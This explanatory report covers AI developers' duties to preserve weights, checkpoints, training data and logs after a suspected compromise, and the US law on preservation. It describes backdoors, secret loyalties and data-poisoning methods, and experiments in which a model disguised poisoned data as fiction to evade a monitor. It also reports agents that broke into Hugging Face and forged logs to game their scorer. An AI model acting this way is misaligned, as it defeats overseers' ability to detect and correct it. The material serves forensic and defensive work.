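# Evidence retention duties for AI developers after a suspected model compromise

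## Suspected compromise, repair and the loss of evidence

Evidence retention duties are legal obligations to keep the material needed to work out later what happened. For a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), that material includes the model itself, its training records, and the logs of what it did in use. The duties matter most when a developer suspects that someone has tampered with a model. Stopping the harm usually means changing the model, replacing it or taking it out of service, and any of these steps can destroy the evidence of how the model was tampered with and who did it.

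### The parts of a model and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of weights to capture the patterns in them. According to incident responders at Cisco, the trained model contains only those patterns and not the original data. Finding out which examples a model learned from therefore requires the training data as well as the weights.

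Training data may come from public websites, code repositories, data brokers, paid labellers or other AI systems. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces AI systems leave for investigators, that datasets often carry metadata showing where an item came from, even though training never uses it. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. They do this mainly because training is expensive and may take several attempts, but a series of checkpoints also lets an investigator see when a behaviour appeared.

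Developers continue to train models after launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to one ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, in about a year. For each update, the company trained a base model further on ideal responses, then rewarded it for answers that scored well. One product name can therefore refer to several sets of weights, and an investigator has to establish which set was running on the day in question.

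Ordinary software surrounds the weights. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the company running a product places before each user's conversation. Changing it changes the model's behaviour immediately, without changing the weights. Logs record users' requests, the model's responses, the tools it used and who inside the company opened or altered which file.

The developer that trained a model, the host that stores or runs it, and the client that uses it may each hold different evidence. The host, such as a cloud provider or public model repository, may not have built the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering customers towards a fraudulent product. The firm can collect prompts, logs and transaction records, while the developer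 has the weights and training data. The regulator starts with reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of a chip's working memory may last less than a single request. Logs usually survive, so the main difficulty is often that no one turned logging on. Weights and training data are the most stable. The developer therefore tends to hold the evidence that best explains an incident, and the injured party cannot get it. But weights are stable only as long as their holder doesn't change them. In the invented case, the regulator later learns that the developer has already updated the model.

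### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Here, a compromise is a hidden, unauthorised change to a model's behaviour. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) separates two broad kinds. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to spot because a weakened model does badly on standard tests.

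Subversion is harder to find. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase, or signs that the model is working on government software. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass its tests. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation (the principal). Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on the principal's behalf without needing a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines secret loyalties more broadly, by whom the behaviour serves and whether anyone disclosed it. This definition is more useful for evidence law because it covers a backdoor that serves a principal. It also makes the training records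 important, because in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models rarely found the loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples.

The culprit might be a foreign intelligence service, an employee or another AI system that tampers with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne focus particularly on executives, who can often override security controls and may influence the internal review. This is a problem for any rule that leaves preservation to the company, because the person deciding what evidence to keep could be a suspect.

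In information security terms, stealing a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality, while tampering with them is a breach of integrity. Copying the weights does not change the original, so there is nothing in the model to repair, and the evidence is mostly in access logs and network records. An intruder may do both, however, so a company that has found a theft cannot assume that the thief changed nothing.

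It is much harder to tell a compromise from an ordinary bug. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for weeks that its quality had dropped. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated product changes, including a new line in the system prompt meant to make answers shorter, and the weights were unaffected. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the faults. Microsoft says such problems are generally hard to diagnose because a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, and because the cause of a bad answer is not a single faulty line of code that an engineer can find and replay.

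Some changes are unauthorised without being clearly malicious. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to a company cofounder, the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. Users could read Grok's prompt and spotted the instruction, and xAI removed it. Three months later Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In both cases the useful evidence was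 the history of the prompt and the record of who had edited it, and the model's weights would have helped an investigator little.

### What each repair overwrites

Remediation is any step that removes or suppresses the suspected fault. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry project, sorts the options by whether they act on the data, the model, the deployment or the output. These options differ greatly in what evidence they put at risk.

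| Remediation | What it changes | What may be lost without a copy |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or output filter | The instructions or checks around the model | The old prompt and settings; the weights survive |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Which weights the servers load | Nothing at first, but the suspect weights become surplus files that a storage clean-up may delete |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | The weights | The faulty weights, if the new ones replace them in storage |
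| Cleaning the training data | The dataset | The planted examples and the metadata on their origin |
| Resetting memory or a document store | Saved conversations and reference material | The text that may have set off the behaviour |
| Withdrawing and deleting the model | Everything the developer chooses to delete | Weights, checkpoints and configuration |

Developers can make these repairs quickly. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become far too flattering. The company changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Nobody suspected foul play, and OpenAI kept studying the causes afterwards. If somebody had planted the fault, the first repair would probably still have come before any outside investigator heard of it.

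The loss of evidence is avoidable, because a developer can copy the weights before replacing them. A complete copy of the model, its configuration and its related records, taken before remediation, is a snapshot. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends something close to this, advising responders to make forensic copies and copy the weights before containment, the stage at which they limit the damage. It also tells them to maintain a chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it. However, this advice appears in a detailed table well into the document. The short checklist in the executive summary, which a responder in a hurry is more likely to have read, goes from triage to rollback to retraining without mentioning a copy.

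Microsoft tells responders to put containment before investigation. Copying a model is not investigating it, so this conflicts with the Coalition's advice only if making the snapshot would leave a dangerous model running for longer.

Logs can be lost even if no one repairs the model. Many companies delete them on a schedule, often for good privacy reasons, and Microsoft acknowledges that privacy defaults limit the records available to investigators. A developer could save a perfect copy of the weights and still lose the logs if it doesn't pause scheduled deletion.

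### Three duties that are easy to confuse

A record-keeping duty requires someone to create and keep certain records whether or not anything has gone wrong. American securities brokers have such a duty for their communications, and the European Union's AI Act imposes one for the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems. The duty covers only the records listed in the rule, so a rule about logs does not prohibit a developer from overwriting weights.

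A preservation duty begins with an event or a suspicion. From then on, whoever has the duty must stop altering or deleting existing evidence, including evidence that no rule required anyone to create. The duty cannot restore logs that were deleted before it began. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds* (2007), guidance from an American legal research group, notes that the duty can come from common law, statutes, regulations or a court order. Losing, altering or destroying evidence in breach of the duty is called spoliation.

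A litigation hold is an organisation's internal instruction to suspend deletion because it expects a lawsuit or investigation. It is the usual way to carry out a preservation duty, though lawyers sometimes use the phrase for the duty itself. According to guidelines from The Sedona Conference, cited in a white paper by the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, a hold should cover only information that may be relevant to the case. Under later Sedona guidelines, the organisation should release the hold once the duty ends so that normal deletion can resume.

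The Sedona Conference cites the American case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* to show that a retention rule does not necessarily create a preservation duty that private parties can enforce. The court held in 2003 that the plaintiff was not an intended beneficiary of the records regulation at issue. A legislature could therefore require AI developers to keep extensive records without giving a client harmed by a faulty model any right to enforce that requirement.

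### A coding model that weakens security checks

In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers that its deployed coding model has been weakening security checks in one client's software. No other client appears to be affected. The developer can retrain the model within three days, and it deletes its logs after 30 days. Nobody yet knows whether the cause was an accident, an outsider or an employee.

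An accident is a serious possibility. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public, on 50 coding tasks with varying descriptions of the customer. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt gave no such description, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the pattern, which looks very like a backdoor from outside, was an unintended side effect of political training. Even with the full weights to test, CrowdStrike lacked the information to determine the cause.

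An outsider could have planted examples in public code that the developer later collected for training. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher who, working alone, did this to DeepSeek-R1 through public repositories. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. An employee would have had easier ways to plant examples, because the data for the later stages of training is mostly private and an insider can see which examples the filters let through.

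The developer has good reason to retrain at once, since the client may be shipping insecure software every day. Meanwhile, the logs expire after 30 days, so if the fault is older than that on the day of discovery, the record of its first appearance is already gone. By the time the retrained model is ready, three more days of logs are gone. After a month, no log from before the discovery remains. A month is a short time for this kind of attack. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a developer takes nine months to notice that its coding agent is compromised.

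The developer could copy the faulty weights this afternoon, but it may not be obliged to. Any duty to keep the weights might also cover the checkpoints, the training data, the system prompts and the record of which employees handled them. The duty might begin when an engineer first suspects a compromise, or only when the client threatens to sue. The client, a regulator, the police and a court could each want the evidence, and each might need it for a different length of time.

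## What weights, training records and logs can prove

An investigator examining the coding model that weakens one client's security checks would need to find out whether the model has hidden behaviour, when that behaviour was introduced, who introduced it, and what the model has since done to the client's software. No single file can establish all four, and some of the best evidence is in places that an engineer repairing a model would never think to copy.

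| Evidence | What an investigator can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Whether the model misbehaves, and under what conditions | When the behaviour arrived, who caused it, what it did in use |
| Earlier checkpoints | Between which two points in training the behaviour appeared | Which person or process caused it |
| Training data and its order | Which examples taught the behaviour, and where they came from | Whether someone planted them on purpose |
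| Reward and fine-tuning code | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and who edited the code | Whether that version of the code is the one that ran |
| System prompts and configuration | What instructions the model had on a given day | Anything the model learned in training |
| Inference logs | What the model did, and to whom | Why it did so |
| Staff access logs | Which accounts touched which files, and when | Who was using the account, and with what intention |

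### Final weights

Anyone with the faulty weights can run the model and question it as often as they like, but the experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* show the limits of this. The researchers took three Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They trained the models to encourage political violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views favouring that politician. The training used about 60,000 synthetic conversations, including many in which the model refused because the condition was missing or the politician was someone else. This secret loyalty activated in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at every model size, and in at most 2.5%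 of those that did not.

The researchers then played the auditor at five levels of knowledge. At level 1 the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 that they can have secret loyalties. At level 3 the auditor also knew the condition that triggered the loyalty, at level 4 the politician's name instead, and at level 5 both. At each level the researchers tried five techniques, such as asking the model outright or writing the first words of its answer for it, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model. They detected nothing at levels 1 to 3. At level 4 the best result was 17%, from direct questions to the 7B model. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably separate the loyal models from the untrained ones until it was given both the name and the condition.

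Given both facts, Petri elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An incriminating answer from the suspect model therefore proves little until someone has asked a clean version the same questions.

An auditor without a lead could test every plausible beneficiary with every plausible condition. With 100 candidates for each, that is 10,000 combinations, or 200,000 conversations at 20 per combination. The weights are much more useful to an investigator who also has a record of the model misbehaving, because the record provides a lead.

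With the weights, an investigator can also examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while working on an input. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and in over 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to carry this suspicion, the model misbehaved up to 8% or 9% of the time under some settings. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming. Still, the ordinary test had found no misbehaviour, and the researchers needed the weights to investigate further.

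Old model weights may become more informative with time, because tools for examining a model's internals are improving quickly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into readable text. It trains one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description, so the description has to contain information about the activation. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. An investigator could now apply the tool to a model from 2024 if someone had kept the weights. Saved transcripts would not be enough, because the tool is built from copies of the model.

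Another reason to expect old weights to become more valuable is that an attacker cannot retrain the saved copy to evade a detection method invented years later. Attackers can train a model to evade existing methods, and Henry cites work that reduced one kind of internal detector's success rate to zero this way. But they have to know the detector or control the training.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the need for forensic investigation of models is growing and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into it. According to the same update, the team is also moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how a network works, and towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critical commentary on the text-translation method, warns that the method's descriptions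 can contain false claims and vary with the network layer being examined. A court should probably treat such a description as a lead to check by other means. The reason to keep weights is that better tools may be developed, and nobody can recreate the weights once they are gone.

A repaired model is a poor substitute for the original as evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Retraining might likewise hide a backdoor without removing it, so the developer needs the unrepaired weights to check the repair.

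### Earlier checkpoints

An investigator who has a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour can date its onset fairly mechanically, by running the prompt on each saved checkpoint and finding the first that shows the behaviour. If the behaviour persists once it appears, the investigator does not need to test every checkpoint. Testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, locates the change among 100 checkpoints in about seven rounds.

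A developer that keeps only the final checkpoint may have no sign that a backdoor ever existed, because a backdoor can appear and then disappear during training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in small models by several methods. When training adjusted all of a model's weights, the hidden behaviour usually appeared and then fell back to 0% later in training.

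A backdoor can also be easier to detect in an intermediate checkpoint than in the finished model. For comparison with its secret loyalty, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tests a simple backdoor in which one odd sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor began to work after 640 training samples and worked every time by 896. At around 1,024 samples, the model also made the declaration in response to 21% of ordinary prompts, but by 16,000 samples this had fallen to 1%. Someone questioning the early checkpoint would have found the backdoor within minutes, without knowing the trigger.

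The more often a developer saves checkpoints, the more precisely an investigator can date a compromise. If the developer saves one every 10,000 samples, the simple backdoor is absent from one file and complete in the next, and any of the 10,000 samples in between could be responsible. The more complicated loyalty needed the full training set to reach its 70%, so it would appear as a gradual rise across checkpoints.

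If a developer deletes a model's checkpoints, training the model again would be expensive and might not reproduce the fault. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They tested 12 open models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, repeating the training with different random starting conditions, and only two of the models developed the problem consistently.

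Checkpoints also provide the clean version investigators need for comparison. Shone and Dunlap found hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. A developer that keeps the suspect weights but deletes the previous version can't use that method.

### Training data and its order

The auditors could hardly find the secret loyalty by questioning the model, but they did much better when they examined the training data. The researchers trained three more 7B models on datasets in which planted conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, and ordinary chat made up the rest. They kept exposure to planted samples at about 48,000 per model, so that only the amount of ordinary chat changed. Then they drew 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each one was on a scale of 1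 to 5.

| Planted share of the data | How often the loyalty activated | Best questioning technique, politician's name known | Conversations rated 5 that were planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

These numbers are very small, and the last column shows how often a top rating was right, not how much the monitor missed. A hundred conversations from the first dataset should include 12 or 13 planted ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the planted conversations. This may not matter to an investigator, who needs only one planted conversation to start from. The planted conversations were also easy for the monitor to detect because they urged users towards violence on behalf of a named politician.

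A random sample would almost always miss a smaller attack. In the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor. If someone hid that many among a billion others, a random sample of 100 documents would include one of them about once in 40,000 attempts. The monitor would have to read all the documents, which is possible only if the developer has kept them.

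Two experiments from late 2026 suggest that keeping only the examples a filter flagged as suspicious would lose the evidence when the attacker is competent, although it would save money and better protect people's privacy. In the first, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model try to corrupt a small research model through its training data without being caught by a monitor much like the ones Anthropic relies on for its own training. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, usually by disguising the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play, so an archive of flagged examples would contain none of this material.

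In a second experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The new model never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without any instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

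Adding harmless data had activated the backdoor. Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4%. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from every example.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. In the first dataset, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so training can tie the German to either one. It tends to pick the task, which is the larger feature, and ordinary conversation contains no number lists to set it off. The harmless lists present the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts it. They express this as a formula for the share of the trait, L, that the model shows when it meets the trigger:

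L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. a is how strongly training resists changes tied to the task, and c is how strongly it resists changes tied to the trigger. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. The formula is a simplification and doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean ones.

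The effect also occurred with behaviour worse than speaking German. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. When the model later saw that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before this training. When only 20% of the data was cheating and the rest was the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%. When school mathematics problems replaced the honest answers, it was 6.0%.

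An investigator who receives only the suspicious examples, trains a test model on them and finds nothing wrong might therefore clear the data that caused the fault. Getting the right answer also requires the same harmless data that the developer used. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, mostly using a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so nobody knows how common the effect is in the training of large commercial models. The effect is still a good reason to distrust an archive that someone has already sorted into suspicious and harmless data.

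Number lists that carry a preference for German are an example of subliminal learning. Anthropic reports that one model's traits can pass to another through data that looks benign, but only if the two share the same base model. Developers should therefore also record which model generated any AI-written data, because an investigator may not be able to trace a trait to its source by examining the data alone.

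If the behaviour appeared between the 62nd and 63rd checkpoints, the investigator needs the order of the training data to identify the examples that the model saw in that interval. A developer usually shuffles the data with a random number generator, so it can preserve the order in little storage by keeping the generator's starting value (the seed), the list of files and the program that read them. The way the examples are grouped into batches, the small sets that the model learns from at each step, can also affect the outcome. In the German experiment, the backdoor weakened again once the poisoned examples were spread so thinly that the average batch held less than one.

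Researchers are also trying to trace bad outputs back to the training examples behind them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests one approach on models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. A gradient is the direction in which an example would push the weights during training, and the paper tests whether the insecure code and the later harmful outputs have similar gradients. Computing gradients requires both the weights and the data, so a developer can use this method only if it has kept both.

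Finding the planted examples does not by itself identify who planted them. Metadata may lead to a web address, a contractor or an internal upload. A web address that hosted poisoned code might belong to the attacker, to someone the attacker hacked, or to a careless programmer whose bad habits the model learned.

### Reward and fine-tuning code

Some faults do not come from planted examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An employee who wanted the coding model to weaken security checks could alter the scoring program to give slightly higher marks to code without them, and the dataset of tasks would show no sign of tampering.

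Software teams normally keep their code in a version-control system, which records each change with a time and an account name. This makes code some of the best evidence of who did what. Recognising sabotage in the code is harder. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026*, a research roundup, describes a test on 11 sabotaged AI-safety research codebases. The best AI auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of sabotaged from honest code. People with AI help scored slightly lower. A harmful change also looks much the same in the code whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

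Developers should also preserve the routine settings in the fine-tuning code. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating weights, with a simpler one called SGD, the German backdoor did not form. In another of their experiments, training with SGD passed on the unwanted trait but didn't tie it to the trigger. An investigator who reran the training with the same data but a different algorithm could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about what the data does.

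Version control contains the code that engineers saved, which may differ from the code that the servers ran. The training job's record should identify the exact version it used. Otherwise, someone can claim that the suspicious version never ran.

### System prompts and configuration

The unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 did not change the model's weights, so a forensic examination of the weights would not have revealed it.

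With the old and new prompts, however, an investigator could have run those weights on the same questions with each prompt. If the strange answers appeared only with the new one, that would have established the cause in an afternoon. The edit history would then show when the prompt was changed and from which account, and the review system would show no matching approval. The investigator would need login records to identify who used the account.

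All of this evidence is easy to destroy by accident. If a company stores only the current version of each prompt, fixing a prompt erases the evidence. Outsiders can't reliably recover it. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its prompt, but the result may be incomplete or wrong, and this doesn't work for a prompt the company has already replaced.

Besides setting the prompt, a company's configuration may send some customers to a different version of a model or attach a small fine-tuned add-on for one client. These settings are among the first things to check in the coding case, where only one client is affected.

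### Inference logs, reasoning traces and tool calls

Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference logs are the developer's only record of what the model did to real people. An investigator can use the weights to show that the coding model can remove a security check, but needs the log or the client's own copy of the exchange to show that it removed one from the client's payment system on a particular day.

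Logs also give investigators the lead that the auditors in the secret-loyalty experiments lacked. If the bad answers all went to one client, the investigator has a likely target and real prompts that triggered the behaviour. Replaying and varying those prompts is far easier than guessing among thousands of combinations.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may log this text. It can reveal a motive, or an instruction that the model found in a document, but it is an unreliable account of why the model acted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. As this trend continues, logs of reasoning will leave out more of what led to the answer.

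Models may also tamper with the record. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the program that scored them. Henry quotes METR's estimate that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful spoofing, all of it on a small scale, though METR could not rule out having missed better forgeries. Incomplete records can mislead as much as forged ones. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts after the investigators noted that the earlier set was incomplete.

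Investigators should rely most on records that the model cannot write to. When a model uses a tool, such as to run a command or edit a file, the server that carries out the request can keep its own log of what it received and did. If the transcript differs from the server's log, investigators should usually trust the log. Logs this detailed also contain users' private conversations, which limits how long a company may keep them.

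### Staff access logs

To identify a culprit, an investigator has to look at the company's ordinary security records, such as logins, file access, approvals and the list of who could change what. None of the evidence inside a model shows who was responsible.

Access logs become useful once other evidence has narrowed the time. Suppose tests on a coding model's checkpoints show that the fault entered between 2 and 4 March. The data order shows that the model was then training on a batch of programming exercises, and the metadata shows that an internal account uploaded 400 of them on 27 February. The access log for that account on that day might show how the fault got in. Without the earlier steps, the investigator would have to search months of routine activity by hundreds of engineers, nearly all of whom had a good reason to open the files.

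Even a perfect access log identifies only the account that was used, not the person who used it. Someone may have stolen the password, or several engineers may share an automated account that runs training jobs. Administrators may also be able to edit the logs, and a senior executive could order one to do so. A company can guard against tampering by sending a copy of each entry, as it occurs, to storage that nobody can alter and that the people under suspicion don't control. It has to set this up before a compromise is suspected, because a preservation duty that begins only then can't make earlier entries trustworthy.

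### How to take a snapshot

The developer should first suspend scheduled log deletion, then copy the model as the servers run it. Companies often compress a model for everyday use by storing each parameter with less precision, so the version in service may be a different file from the last training checkpoint and may behave slightly differently. Copying 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

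The developer next computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for both the original and the copy, and checks that the two match. The common standard SHA-256 produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing one parameter out of a trillion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer then lists the hashes of all the files and hashes the list, so that a single line of text identifies the entire snapshot. At a gigabyte per second, hashing 2 terabytes takes a little over half an hour.

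A hash kept only in the developer's own files proves little, since whoever swapped the weights could also swap the hash. The developer should therefore send it to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the date, or lodge it with a lawyer or regulator. Sharing the hash exposes no trade secrets because it reveals nothing about the model. If the developer later produces altered weights, their hash won't match the one held outside. This is an inexpensive safeguard in case the person in charge of the evidence is also a suspect, but it can't detect tampering that took place before the hash was made.

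After taking the snapshot, the developer keeps a chain-of-custody record with a date and time for each entry. Investigators work on further copies and leave the snapshot untouched. The developer also has to store the snapshot securely, since it may be a working copy of a dangerous model.

To rerun the model faithfully, an investigator needs the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), the system prompt, any add-ons, the tool definitions, the software that runs the model and the settings that control randomness. If the model retrieved content from a website or a client's files, those may have changed since, so the log has to contain what the model received at the time.

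Even with all of this evidence, the model may not give the same answer twice. Small rounding differences, caused by different chips or changes in server load, can change one word and therefore the rest of the answer. Investigators should compare how often a behavior occurs over many runs instead of looking for an exact repeat. Detecting a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 (19% versus 27.2%) would take roughly 400 runs under each condition.

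### What storage costs

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Henry puts Kimi K3, a model with public weights, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision.

A checkpoint from which training can resume is much bigger because it also includes the optimiser state, the values that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. These are commonly two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight, at four bytes each, which adds 12 terabytes to the original 2.

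The table below uses round prices close to those large cloud companies have listed in recent years, at $20 per terabyte per month for immediately accessible storage and $1 for archives that take hours to retrieve. Log size varies by business, so the table is based on an assumed service with 100 million requests a day and 20 kilobytes of text per request. It also includes a training set of 20 trillion tokens (the units of text a model processes) at four bytes each.

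| Item | Size | Ready storage, per month | Archive, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | $40 | $2 |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 200 TB | $4,000 | $200 |
| 100 checkpoints with optimiser state | 1,400 TB | $28,000 | $1,400 |
| Training text | 80 TB | $1,600 | $80 |
| One month of logs | 60 TB | $1,200 | $60 |

If the checkpoints include the optimiser state, they make up about 90% of the total. Keeping everything for a year, with full checkpoints, would cost around $370,000 in ready storage or around $18,500 in an archive. A second copy for safety would double either cost.

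Most of this expense is avoidable, because testing a checkpoint for bad behaviour takes only the weights. The optimiser state is useful for replaying training, which an investigator will want to do only around the time the fault entered. A developer could keep full checkpoints for the few weeks it takes to date the fault, then delete the optimiser state from all but the checkpoints closest to that date.

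Logs can take up more storage than the checkpoints in a business built on coding agents, which send whole files back and forth. At 200 kilobytes per request, the month of logs grows to 600 terabytes, three times the size of 100 weights-only checkpoints. A single client's logs are much smaller. If the client in the coding case sends 100,000 requests a day at the original 20 kilobytes, a month of its logs comes to 60 gigabytes and costs a little over a dollar a month to store.

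Examining the evidence will usually cost more than storing it. Just loading two terabytes of weights fills the memory of roughly eight to 16 high-end AI chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 16 of them cost about $8,000 a week, enough to keep the final weights in ready storage for more than 16 years.

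## The duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or investigation

The developer may have no legal obligation to keep the coding model's faulty weights, even though copying them would take little time or money and losing them would be hard to explain. In the United States, civil courts can penalise a party that loses evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, and prosecutors can charge anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation. Both rules depend on what people at the company expected or intended, and very little on how dangerous the model was.

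### When the duty begins

The civil duty comes from common law, which judges develop case by case. It begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, so it can bind a company months before anyone sues. Lawyers usually cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003), in which Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued the bank UBS for discrimination. UBS had lost six monthly backup tapes and part of a seventh, and Judge Scheindlin had to decide what to do about the loss.

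Zubulake filed an official discrimination charge in August 2001 and sued in February 2002. UBS argued that it had recycled the tapes by mistake, before Zubulake sued or asked for them. Scheindlin held that UBS's duty to preserve evidence had begun in April 2001. By then colleagues were marking emails about Zubulake as privileged legal communications, although no lawyer had received them, and Zubulake's supervisor later admitted that a lawsuit had been at the back of his mind. Scheindlin wrote that one or two employees' worries about a lawsuit would not generally bind a whole firm, but that almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake had recognised the risk.

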